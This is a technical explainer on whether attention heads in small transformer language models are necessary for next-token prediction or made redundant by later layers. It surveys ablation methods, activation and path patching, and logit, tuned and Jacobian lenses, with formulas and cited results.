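# Are the attention heads identified in small language models necessary for predicting the next token, or do later layers make them redundant?

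## What is an attention head's role, and what would make the head necessary?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, each containing several small units called attention heads.

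Since 2021, researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study which computations a trained network performs, have named some of these heads after what they do. One kind copies people's names to the output, and another continues repeated sequences. A head's role is a short description of what it does on some class of inputs. Whether the model would predict worse without the head is a separate question. Even if a head performs its role on every prompt tested, the model may predict just as well without it, because another part of the network compensates.

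### From text to a prediction

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and many thousands in a large one. In each layer, attention heads then carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP processes each position separately. Both take the current vectors as input and add their outputs to them.

The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever a head adds stays available to every later layer unless a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

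The final vector at a position is therefore a plain sum of component outputs, a fact from which Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, build their measurements. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads each:

$$r = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l\right)$$

Here $e$ is the vector for the token and its position, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which appears throughout this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Leaving out constants, its sum has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

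To get a prediction, the model divides $r$ by a measure of its own size, $\sigma(r)$, and compares the result with a fixed vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logit}_t = \frac{r \cdot u_t}{\sigma(r)}$$

The logit is the token's score. The model turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to one, so only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the correct token's logit is 1 higher than another token's, the odds between the two are about 2.7 to 1. If it is 3 higher, they are about 20 to 1. In many experiments, researchers report the logit difference between the correct token and a chosen wrong one.

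### Where a head attends and what it writes

At position $i$, a head scores the current position and every earlier one by comparing residual streams, then turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. These weights settle where the head attends. It then reads a vector from each position through a matrix $W_V$, averages the vectors by weight, and passes the average through a second matrix $W_O$ into the residual stream:

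$$a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes about a token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that this operation separates cleanly from choosing where to attend, and they found a kind of error that results from this separation. Suppose one head in a one-layer model raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and the logit of "bay" after "keep … at". It does both by attending to "keep", and what it writes about "keep" does not depend on whether the current word is "in" or "at". The head therefore also raises the logit of "bay" after "keep … in".

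A role usually describes both operations. These six recur below:

| Role | Where the head attends | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The token just before the current one | That token's identity, for later layers to read |
| Induction head | The token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token | A higher logit for that following token |
| Name mover head | A name earlier in the text | A higher logit for that name |
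| Copy suppression head | An earlier token that previous layers already predict | A lower logit for that token |
| Function vector head | Worked examples in the prompt | A vector that encodes the task the examples share |
| Retrieval head | The relevant passage in a long text | The content of that passage, for copying |

Evidence for a head's role comes mostly from observing what the head does. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested both where the name mover heads of GPT-2 small attend and what they write. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a store together, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". On such prompts, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name, here Mary. When the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's $W_O W_V$, the input name was among the top five output tokens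 more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested induction heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which rules out memorized phrases as the explanation. These measurements are all good evidence of what the heads do, but not of whether the heads are necessary, because none of them involves removing a head.

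The role assigned to a head can also leave out part of what the head does. In the Mary and John sentences, Wang and colleagues found induction heads whose output marked that a name had already occurred. Later heads used that mark to avoid predicting the repeated name, which is nearly the opposite of an induction head's usual role of continuing a repetition.

### Why the roles come from small models

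Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. In these models, the logits are a sum over paths, each leading from an input token through at most two heads to the output, and a researcher can multiply the matrices along a path to see which tokens it promotes. GPT-3 had 96 layers, with MLP layers between the attention layers, and the group admitted they had much less success understanding MLP layers.

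An induction head needs a model with at least two layers. The head finds its target by checking which token came before each position, and a previous-token head in an earlier layer has to write that information first. Induction heads did appear in the two-layer models. Olsson and colleagues could not repeat the exact analysis in large models, where they relied mainly on correlations.

Researchers next moved up to GPT-2 small, which has MLP layers and was trained on ordinary text, but has few enough heads (144) to test each one individually. Wang and colleagues wanted to explain a natural behavior in such a model in enough detail that others could check the explanation, and they identified a circuit of 26 heads.

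Small models have a drawback for studying necessity, though. A head in the second layer of a two-layer model has no later heads that its removal could affect, while a head in the middle of GPT-2 small has dozens.

### Necessary, sufficient, redundant

An attention head is necessary for a prediction if removing it, by replacing its output with an uninformative value while the model runs, makes that prediction clearly worse. A head is sufficient if restoring its output alone in an otherwise disrupted run brings the prediction back. It is redundant if removing it has little effect because other components can supply the same contribution. Removing an idle head, which contributes nothing to the prediction, also has no effect, so a single removal that has little effect doesn't show whether the head is redundant or idle.

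Elhage and colleagues noted that heads might be redundant even in the simplest case, a one-layer model, where a head might show no weight for some token merely because another head attends to that token and does the same job.

A component can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" onto the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit for "Prize". Disrupting the head makes the completion fail, so the head is necessary. When the model runs on random words and only the head's output is restored, the model does not predict "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing, so the head is not sufficient. Restoring the neuron's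 output does recover the prediction. If two components could each produce the completion alone, each would be sufficient without being necessary.

Every claim about a head's role or necessity needs a stated scope, starting with the inputs it covers. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping in activations from another prompt finds only the components that handle the difference between the two prompts. If the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in", swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while using the Italian version of the sentence finds components that deal with language. The first test would miss a component that only indicates that the answer is a place, since the answer to both prompts is a place.

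Averages over ordinary text are at the other extreme. The usual measure is loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For instance, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th to see how much the extra context helped.

A head can easily be necessary for a particular prompt without being necessary for average loss. If removing a head adds 2 to the loss on one token in a thousand and nothing elsewhere, the average rises by only 0.002. This is realistic because Rushing and Nanda found that heads strongly promote the correct token on only a small share of tokens, and for part of their analysis they kept just the top 2% of tokens for each head.

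Scope also includes what the experimenter removes, whether one head or a set, and this is where redundancy does most of its damage.

### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took two definitions from the theory of causal inference and applied them to language models. Let $y$ be the logit of the correct token, and replace a component's output $a$ with some other value $\tilde a$. The total effect is the change in $y$ when everything after the component runs again with the new value:

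$$\text{TE} = y(a \to \tilde a,\ \text{later components recomputed}) - y$$

The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had in the intact run. Since the final residual stream is a sum, only one term changes. With the scale $\sigma$ fixed as well, the result is simple:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{(\tilde a - a)\cdot u_t}{\sigma}$$

Both numbers are negative for a helpful head, since removing it lowers the logit. In practice, people flip the sign and say that a head "has a direct effect of 2" when its own output adds 2 to the logit.

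A previous-token head has no direct effect on the prediction, because it acts at an earlier position in the text and a component can directly affect a prediction only from the position where the model makes it. Its total effect may still be large, because the induction head that makes the correct token more likely depends on it. Necessity is hard to judge in the opposite case, where a head has a large direct effect but a small total effect.

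### A model with two heads

A hypothetical model must choose between a correct token and one rival. Head A adds 2 to the correct token's margin over the rival. Head B, in a later layer, adds 2 only when A's signal is missing from the residual stream. The rest of the network adds 1. In a second hypothetical model, A and B each add 1, regardless of what the other does.

| Heads removed | Margin if B substitutes for A | Margin if A and B add 1 each |
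|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

In the first model, neither head is necessary, since removing either one leaves the margin at 3. The pair is necessary for that margin, since removing both lowers it by 2. A has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0. B has a direct effect of 0 in the intact model, so it would seem idle if heads were tested one at a time, but once A is removed, B accounts for 2 of the 3 points.

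In the second model, each head's direct and total effects are both 1, and the effects of removing each head alone add up exactly to the effect of removing both. The two models behave the same when intact and when both heads are removed, but differ when only one is removed.

Whether the two heads count as necessary depends on the measure. Removing both lowers the correct token's odds against its rival from about 20 to 1 to about 2.7 to 1, but the correct token still leads by 1 logit. An experimenter who only counted correct answers would therefore conclude that even the pair is unnecessary.

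A zero total effect does not prove that a backup exists, either. McGrath and colleagues present two toy models in which removing a component leaves the output unchanged. In the first, a later component substitutes for the missing one, while in the second, no backup exists and the later component simply subtracts whatever the earlier one added.

### An old problem about causes

Philosophers studied cases like these long before transformers existed. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from Ned Hall in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it. If a throw counts as a cause only when the bottle would not have shattered without it, then neither throw is a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the usage that *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal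 Theories of Causality* (2017) treats as standard, an overdetermining cause contributes to an effect without being necessary for it.

If Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through empty air, this is called preemption. Heads A and B in the first toy model are an example, and Mueller classifies the backup heads in real models the same way. He expects removing one head at a time to reveal the first head but not the backup. But if the backup compensates fully, as B does, this reveals neither head.

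The obvious remedy is to remove heads in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples and more than $10^{43}$ possible sets. Mueller suggested removing the heads already found and checking which others begin to matter. This works for preemption, but there is no obvious place to start when causes act simultaneously. He also doubted that the simultaneous kind is common. In 2024 nobody had demonstrated it in a large language model, and he expected that several causes of one effect would usually add up, as in the second toy model, so that removing any one of them would have a measurable effect.

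Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for both patterns in GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. They studied connections between components rather than whole heads, and sorted the connections into three types of gate. Inputs to an OR gate can replace one another, inputs to an ADDER gate contribute separately, and an AND gate needs all of its inputs. They then removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing one connection had little effect at OR gates. At ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one, and at AND gates, removing one had about as much effect as removing two.

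The sorting had already picked out connections that a one-at-a-time removal test tends to miss, which weakens the OR result. The inputs to the gates are more informative. Chen and colleagues matched the components to the roles from the earlier GPT-2 small study and found that the inputs to OR gates came almost exclusively from components with the same role, while AND gates typically combined components with different roles. So it makes sense to look for a head's substitutes among heads that share its role. But the ADDER gates contributed significantly more to the output than either of the other types, which suggests that much of the output on this task comes from components whose contributions add up.

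## How is a head removed, and what does the removal measure?

Removing a head means overwriting its output with another vector, which the experimenter has to choose. Researchers disagree about which vector to use, and the choice can determine whether a head looks necessary.

### Four replacement values

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of these methods, calls it "a clear test of necessity". That's too generous, because a zero vector isn't neutral. A head's output on a text $x$ consists of an average part and a part that varies with the text:

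$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero ablation removes both the part of a head's output that is constant across texts and the part that varies. Suppose a head adds nearly the same vector on every text, and training has fitted the later layers to that vector. Zeroing the head could then ruin the prediction even though its output carried almost no information about the text. Zeroing can also change the scale $\sigma$ by which the model divides its final vector, which affects every logit.

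Mean ablation replaces a head's output with $\mu$, its average over a set of prompts, so it tests only whether the part that varies across those prompts matters. The result depends on the set. If every prompt is a Mary and John sentence, the average may still indicate that a name comes next, and the model loses only the information about which name. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over similar sentences, each with three different names, none repeated.

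A head's average output can also be a vector that the head never writes. For example, if a head writes $v$ on half of the prompts and $-v$ on the other half, its average output is zero. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) notes that no input produces the average activations in the GPT-2 small study.

Resample ablation runs the model on a different text, stores the head's output, and inserts it during the run on the original text. Rushing and Nanda used unrelated text for the first run. The method tests whether the prediction depends on the head responding to the original text. The inserted vector is at least one the head really produces, but it carries information about the wrong text. If a name mover head's output comes from a sentence about Alice, the later layers receive a signal for Alice. The results also vary with the text drawn, so the experimenter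 has to average over many draws.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can damage a model's performance. Deletion removes the information in the output. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes the model process the text as if it were a different text or gives later layers contradictory inputs unlike any in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needed the head.

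Their own method, optimal ablation, inserts the constant vector that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; a)$ is the prediction with the head's output set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Li and Janson start with $a$ at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

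The optimal method does no more damage than any other replacement that is independent of the text. Zero and mean ablation each insert one constant, and resample ablation in effect draws constants at random. The average damage over several constants can't be lower than the damage from the least damaging one. Since all of these methods delete the same information, Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the optimal method's to spoofing.

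On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, spoofing accounted for most of the damage. The table shows the result for the median component among heads and MLP layers. Its last column compares each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names.

| Ablation | Value inserted | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
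|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Output on another text | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | Least damaging constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Optimal ablation can instead understate a head's importance, because the experimenter fits the constant to the prompts under study. If the answer to every prompt were "Paris", the best constant could raise the logit of "Paris", and a head that retrieves the answer would look unnecessary. The constant may also be a vector that the head never writes.

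The choice of replacement also affects how close a whole hand-built circuit looks to the best possible one. Li and Janson compared the hand-built Mary and John circuit with circuits found by automated search, replacing everything outside each circuit. Under optimal ablation, keeping only the best circuit of the same size caused just 29% less damage than keeping only the hand-built one. Under the other replacement methods they tried, automated search found smaller circuits that caused 84 to 85% less damage.

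### Activations that no text produces

Even a vector taken from a real run can put the model in an unnatural state when it is combined with activations from another run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. In this example, all natural activations lie within a disk of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of a point at the disk's right edge with the vertical coordinate of a point at its top edge gives a point $r\sqrt{2}$ from the center, which is outside the disk.

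An unnatural activation is harmless if the later weights cancel out its difference from natural activations. Grant and colleagues call the difference pernicious if it activates pathways that the model doesn't use on natural text. Such a pathway might produce the answer the experimenter expected, which would make a false explanation look correct.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether this is detectable. They planted hidden pathways in four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions activated them. A common check is to measure the distance between an inserted activation and the nearest natural one, with a large distance taken as a warning sign. On a task about pronouns, this distance did worse than chance in all four models at identifying the interventions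 that had succeeded through a planted pathway. A replacement vector's closeness to natural activations is therefore weak evidence that an intervention didn't work through a hidden pathway.

The results for unmodified models are more encouraging. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range. On a subject–verb agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one optimized method's successes relied on such neurons. But Liu and Chen replaced residual stream vectors to steer the model toward a particular answer, rather than ablating heads. They also checked neurons one at a time, so they could have missed unusual combinations of individually normal values.

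### Breaking a clean run or repairing a corrupted one

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another. One prompt is clean, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the other is corrupted, such as "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter can copy in either direction, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions measure different things.

Noising tests whether a head is necessary by copying its activation from a corrupted run into the clean run. The rest of the model still has the clean information, so any component able to substitute for the head can do so. If the prediction still gets worse, the model needed what the head supplied.

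Denoising is the opposite: the experimenter copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. This tests sufficiency, because the rest of the model starts without the clean information and any recovery has to come from the restored activation. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the recovery as a fraction, where $\text{LD}$ is the logit difference:

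$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that restoring the head did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the full clean result.

Heimersheim and Nanda work through what happens when a prediction depends on two heads:

| Experiment on one head | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
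|---|---|---|
| Corrupt it in the clean run | No effect | Prediction fails |
| Restore it in the corrupted run | Prediction recovers | No effect |

When two heads can do the same job, removing them one at a time misses both. Restoring them one at a time (denoising) finds both only if both are active in the clean run. In the earlier toy model, head B contributes nothing while head A is working, so copying B's clean activation into a corrupted run would restore nothing, and denoising would find A but miss B.

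Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of both restoring and removing heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of Mary and John prompts, using corrupted prompts with three different names. The two effects differed most for a name mover head called L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero). Restoring it raised the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. It ranked first among the 144 heads in the restoration test and twelfth in the removal test.

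They call the gap an interaction effect, because it measures how much a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. With $Y$ as the logit difference, it is:

$$\text{interaction} = \underbrace{\big(Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{head removed}}\big)}_{\text{cost of removal}} - \underbrace{\big(Y_{\text{head restored}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}\big)}_{\text{gain from restoration}}$$

For L9H9 this is $0.294 - 2.575 = -2.281$. One would expect a negative value if other heads supply much of the same contribution, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that different arrangements can produce the same sign.

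Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the reverse pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 in the removal test, but only one ranked that high in the restoration test. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so restoring one of these heads still leaves the rest of the circuit without the input it needs. Running only the restoration test would have missed heads that the model depends on.

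The two tests agree much better when the corrupted prompt is similar to the original. When it only swapped the names, their rankings had a correlation of 0.919. With three different names the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

Removing more heads doesn't always lower the logit difference more. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Replacing the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced.

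The result also depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in another name with adding random noise to the name's vector. Noise made one head in the first layer look harmful, although on clean prompts that head helps by signaling that a name has occurred before. Under the noise, the head largely stopped attending to the earlier name, so the experiment was testing a head that no longer behaved normally. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names instead. With either method, patching single heads found at most one of the three name mover heads.

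### Following one path, or freezing everything later

When an experimenter replaces a head's output, every later component receives the change. Path patching limits the change to one receiver. The input of a later component B is a sum that includes the output of head A, so the experimenter can alter that one term for B alone:

$$x_B' = x_B + (\tilde a_A - a_A)$$

B runs on the altered input, while the other components that read from A still receive A's original output. If the prediction gets worse, B was using A's output.

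Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements of components A and B that ordinary patching can't tell apart. In the first, A affects the prediction only through B. In the second, A affects the prediction directly, while B receives A's output and amplifies or partly cancels it. Path patching can distinguish them by testing for a direct path from A to the output, which only the second arrangement has.

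A small effect along one path doesn't make A unnecessary, because A may act through many others. The output of a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small can reach 132 heads in later layers, as well as the MLP layers. Path patching is slow because there are so many paths to test, but Zhang and Nanda concluded that finding the full Mary and John circuit required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

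Freezing goes further and prevents any later component from responding. The experimenter stores the outputs of all later components during the intact run, then removes the head and reuses the stored outputs. The change in the prediction is then the head's direct effect. In one version, Rushing and Nanda also let the model recompute the scale $\sigma$, to isolate the part of the response that comes from normalization.

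Suppose removing a head lowers the correct token's logit by 0.5 when everything later is frozen, but by only 0.2 when the later layers run normally. The later layers have then compensated for 0.3 of the drop. The frozen result alone doesn't show whether a head is necessary, because it misses heads that act only through later components, as previous-token heads do.

### Which number to report

Accuracy, the measure used for the toy model, doesn't change if the correct token stays on top. Probability is continuous, but the effect of a given change in a token's logit depends on the token's starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

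Researchers usually prefer the logit difference between the two names because each component's output adds to it almost linearly. It also cancels out the effect of heads that make both names more likely, which is useful for studying how the model chooses between them.

The logit difference can make damage look like a partial recovery. In a corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the correct one, so a patch that only damages the model can shrink that lead by flattening the whole prediction. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. Some heads lower the correct answer's logit in the intact model, so removing them improves the result. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can miss such heads.

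### An audit of head removal in GPT-2 small

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing program for ablating heads in GPT-2 small and found that it wasn't removing individual heads.

Each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers. The software joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by one output matrix, which gives the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The first 64 numbers in the list come from the first head, but after the multiplication every number can contain contributions from all 12 heads.

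The program zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the multiplication. This removed part of what all the heads wrote together and left most of the chosen head's output in place. The list has 768 entries both before and after the multiplication, so the mistake wouldn't trigger an error message.

Huang gave the model a copying task. Each prompt contained four common words and a period, followed by the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang used 200 prompts, half to select heads and half to test them, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word dropped, in nats, after zeroing each head. A drop of 1 nat cuts the probability to about 37% of its former value.

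The effects measured with the faulty method and the correct one had a correlation of only 0.057, and the five heads with the largest effects were entirely different under the two methods. The faulty method's results therefore couldn't be used to tell which heads matter.

Huang then compared accuracy with log-probability. The intact model got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, but its average log-probability for the correct word was −0.83 nats, or a typical probability of about 44%. Removing a head could therefore make the model much less confident without changing its top choice. On simple addition problems, accuracy was 0.0%, so no removal could lower it, but the log-probability was −7.44 nats and could still rise or fall.

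With the correct method, zeroing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412 nats on the test prompts, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang compared this with 1,000 random draws of five heads, which averaged 0.029 nats, and 1,000 draws of other heads from the same layers, which averaged 0.051. None of these draws had as large an effect as the selected heads. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on both halves of the data, with a correlation of 0.974.

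These results are good evidence that zeroing the selected heads hurts the model more than zeroing arbitrary heads, but the heads may not be specialized for copying. Zeroing them worsened predictions on the addition problems by about 0.273 nats, which is 0.139 nats less than on copying. Random sets of heads showed a gap at least that large often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 prompts per task, in which the gap shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

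The locations of the five heads are another reason not to treat the result as a discovery of induction heads. Three are in the first layer, so no previous-token head in an earlier layer could have supplied the information an induction head needs. Huang does not claim that any of the five performs induction.

In DistilGPT2, a smaller, 72-head relative of GPT-2 small, the two methods again had almost no correlation (0.001) and shared no heads in their top fives. Removing the selected heads worsened prediction by 0.586 nats, compared with 0.080 for random heads. Unlike in GPT-2 small, the effect was clearly stronger for copying than for addition (p = 0.001), so the nonspecific result in GPT-2 small doesn't generalize even to a close relative.

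Huang ran only zero ablation, and names mean and resample ablation as natural checks still to be done. This is a serious limitation because Li and Janson found that, for the median component on the Mary and John task, spoofing caused most of the damage from zeroing. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the share of the 0.412 nats that would remain under optimal ablation is unknown. Huang also removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so a head with a good backup would have scored low and missed the top five.

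### Checks for a claim of necessity

A claim that a head is necessary should pass five checks.

1. The experimenter overwrites the head's output before the output matrix mixes it with the others. Huang's code includes tests that only the requested 64 numbers change. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which zeroes heads at the same point, adds another test: experiments that remove heads in different orders must all reach the same score once no heads are left.

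2. The main measure is continuous, such as logit difference or log-probability, and the model's starting score leaves room for it to fall. Accuracy can accompany it, since a large drop in confidence may still leave every answer correct.

3. Removing the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers, does much less damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 40.6%. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large.

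4. The effect appears on data that played no part in choosing the head. Huang's two halves came from the same template, so they rule out chance in the selection but not dependence on the template. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends testing on separate families of prompts, which is stricter.

5. A second kind of ablation gives a similar result. For the five math heads in Llama-3.1-8B, mean ablation lowered GSM8K performance by 36.3%, close to the 40.6% from zeroing, so most of the loss can't be due to the missing average part of their outputs. If the effect had disappeared under mean ablation, the experiment would have shown only that later layers need some typical vector from those heads, whatever the text.

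## What can the logit lens show about a head, and what can it miss?

The logit lens turns the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a next-token prediction, as if the model had no further layers. The same calculation, applied to one head's output, estimates how much that head adds to a token's logit. Both uses need only a single run of the model, while ablation takes at least one extra run for every head. They are often informative, but they describe the intact model, and whether a head is necessary depends on what the model predicts without it.

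### A prediction from the middle of the model

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain it by splitting the final residual stream into the stream after layer $\ell$ and everything the later layers add:

$$r = r_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} f_k$$

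Here $f_k$ is the combined output of the heads and the MLP in layer $k$. The lens sets the whole sum to zero and applies the model's usual last step to what remains:

$$\text{lens}_\ell(t) = \frac{r_\ell \cdot u_t}{\sigma(r_\ell)}$$

The experimenter saves the residual stream after each layer, computes this score for every token in the vocabulary, and lists the top-scoring token at each layer and position.

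In GPT-2, these predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer, and the early ones are often wrong but plausible. For a text that broke off after "GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction in a 48-layer version was first "oreceptor" and, in later layers, the correct "oregressive". Copying an unusual word happened much later in the network. In a text that had used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated "when people say", "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers.

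### Why an early answer doesn't make later layers idle

If the correct token already ranks first in the logit lens after layer 8 of GPT-2 small (counting from zero), layers 9 to 11 may seem to contribute nothing to the prediction.

If the logit lens ranks the correct token first after layer 8, the model would still predict that token with layers 9 to 11 skipped, because the lens computes exactly what the model would output if those layers all wrote zeros. This doesn't show whether a head in layer 10 is necessary, because that question is about removing the head while the other later components keep running. Suppose the correct token leads by 1 logit after layer 8, a head in layer 9 lowers its margin by 3, and a head in layer 10 raises it by 4. The final margin is 2. Removing only the head in layer 10 leaves the margin at −2, so the model predicts the wrong token.

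Later layers sometimes reverse an early answer. Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts with incorrect worked examples and measured how well each layer's prediction classified a new case. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

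The reading is no better evidence about the heads before layer 8. It shows that together they ranked the correct token first, but not which of them were responsible. It also doesn't show whether another head would have compensated if one had been missing, because the lens was applied to a run with every head present.

### A learned correction for each layer

The logit lens sets the later layers' output to zero, so it has the same weakness as zero ablation. If those layers add roughly the same large vector on every text, the lens leaves out something that the final step normally receives. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers.

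The logit lens also favored some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

Their replacement, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer and applies them before the ordinary lens:

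$$\text{tuned}_\ell(t) = \frac{(A_\ell r_\ell + b_\ell)\cdot u_t}{\sigma(A_\ell r_\ell + b_\ell)}$$

The constant $b_\ell$ can stand in for the average output of the later layers. The matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for gradual changes in how successive layers represent the same information. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

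The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in models of up to 20 billion parameters. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relied on information that the model uses. They searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions with the most influence on the lens, then erased each direction from the model's residual stream. The effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't rely on irrelevant patterns, but several heads can write along the same direction, so it doesn't show that any particular head is necessary.

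The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, which creates a new problem for questions about redundancy. A token may rank first at layer 8 because the residual stream contains clues to the answer, before the model has worked it out. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before giving its color. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red", but it produced only word fragments before layer 58.

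In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text. A better fit in early layers is therefore not evidence that the model has made progress on the particular prompt.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens. It multiplies the stream by a matrix of average derivatives before applying the final step:

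$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r}{\partial r_\ell}\right]$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ gives the effect of a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ on the final stream at the same and later positions, averaged over positions and about a thousand prompts. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

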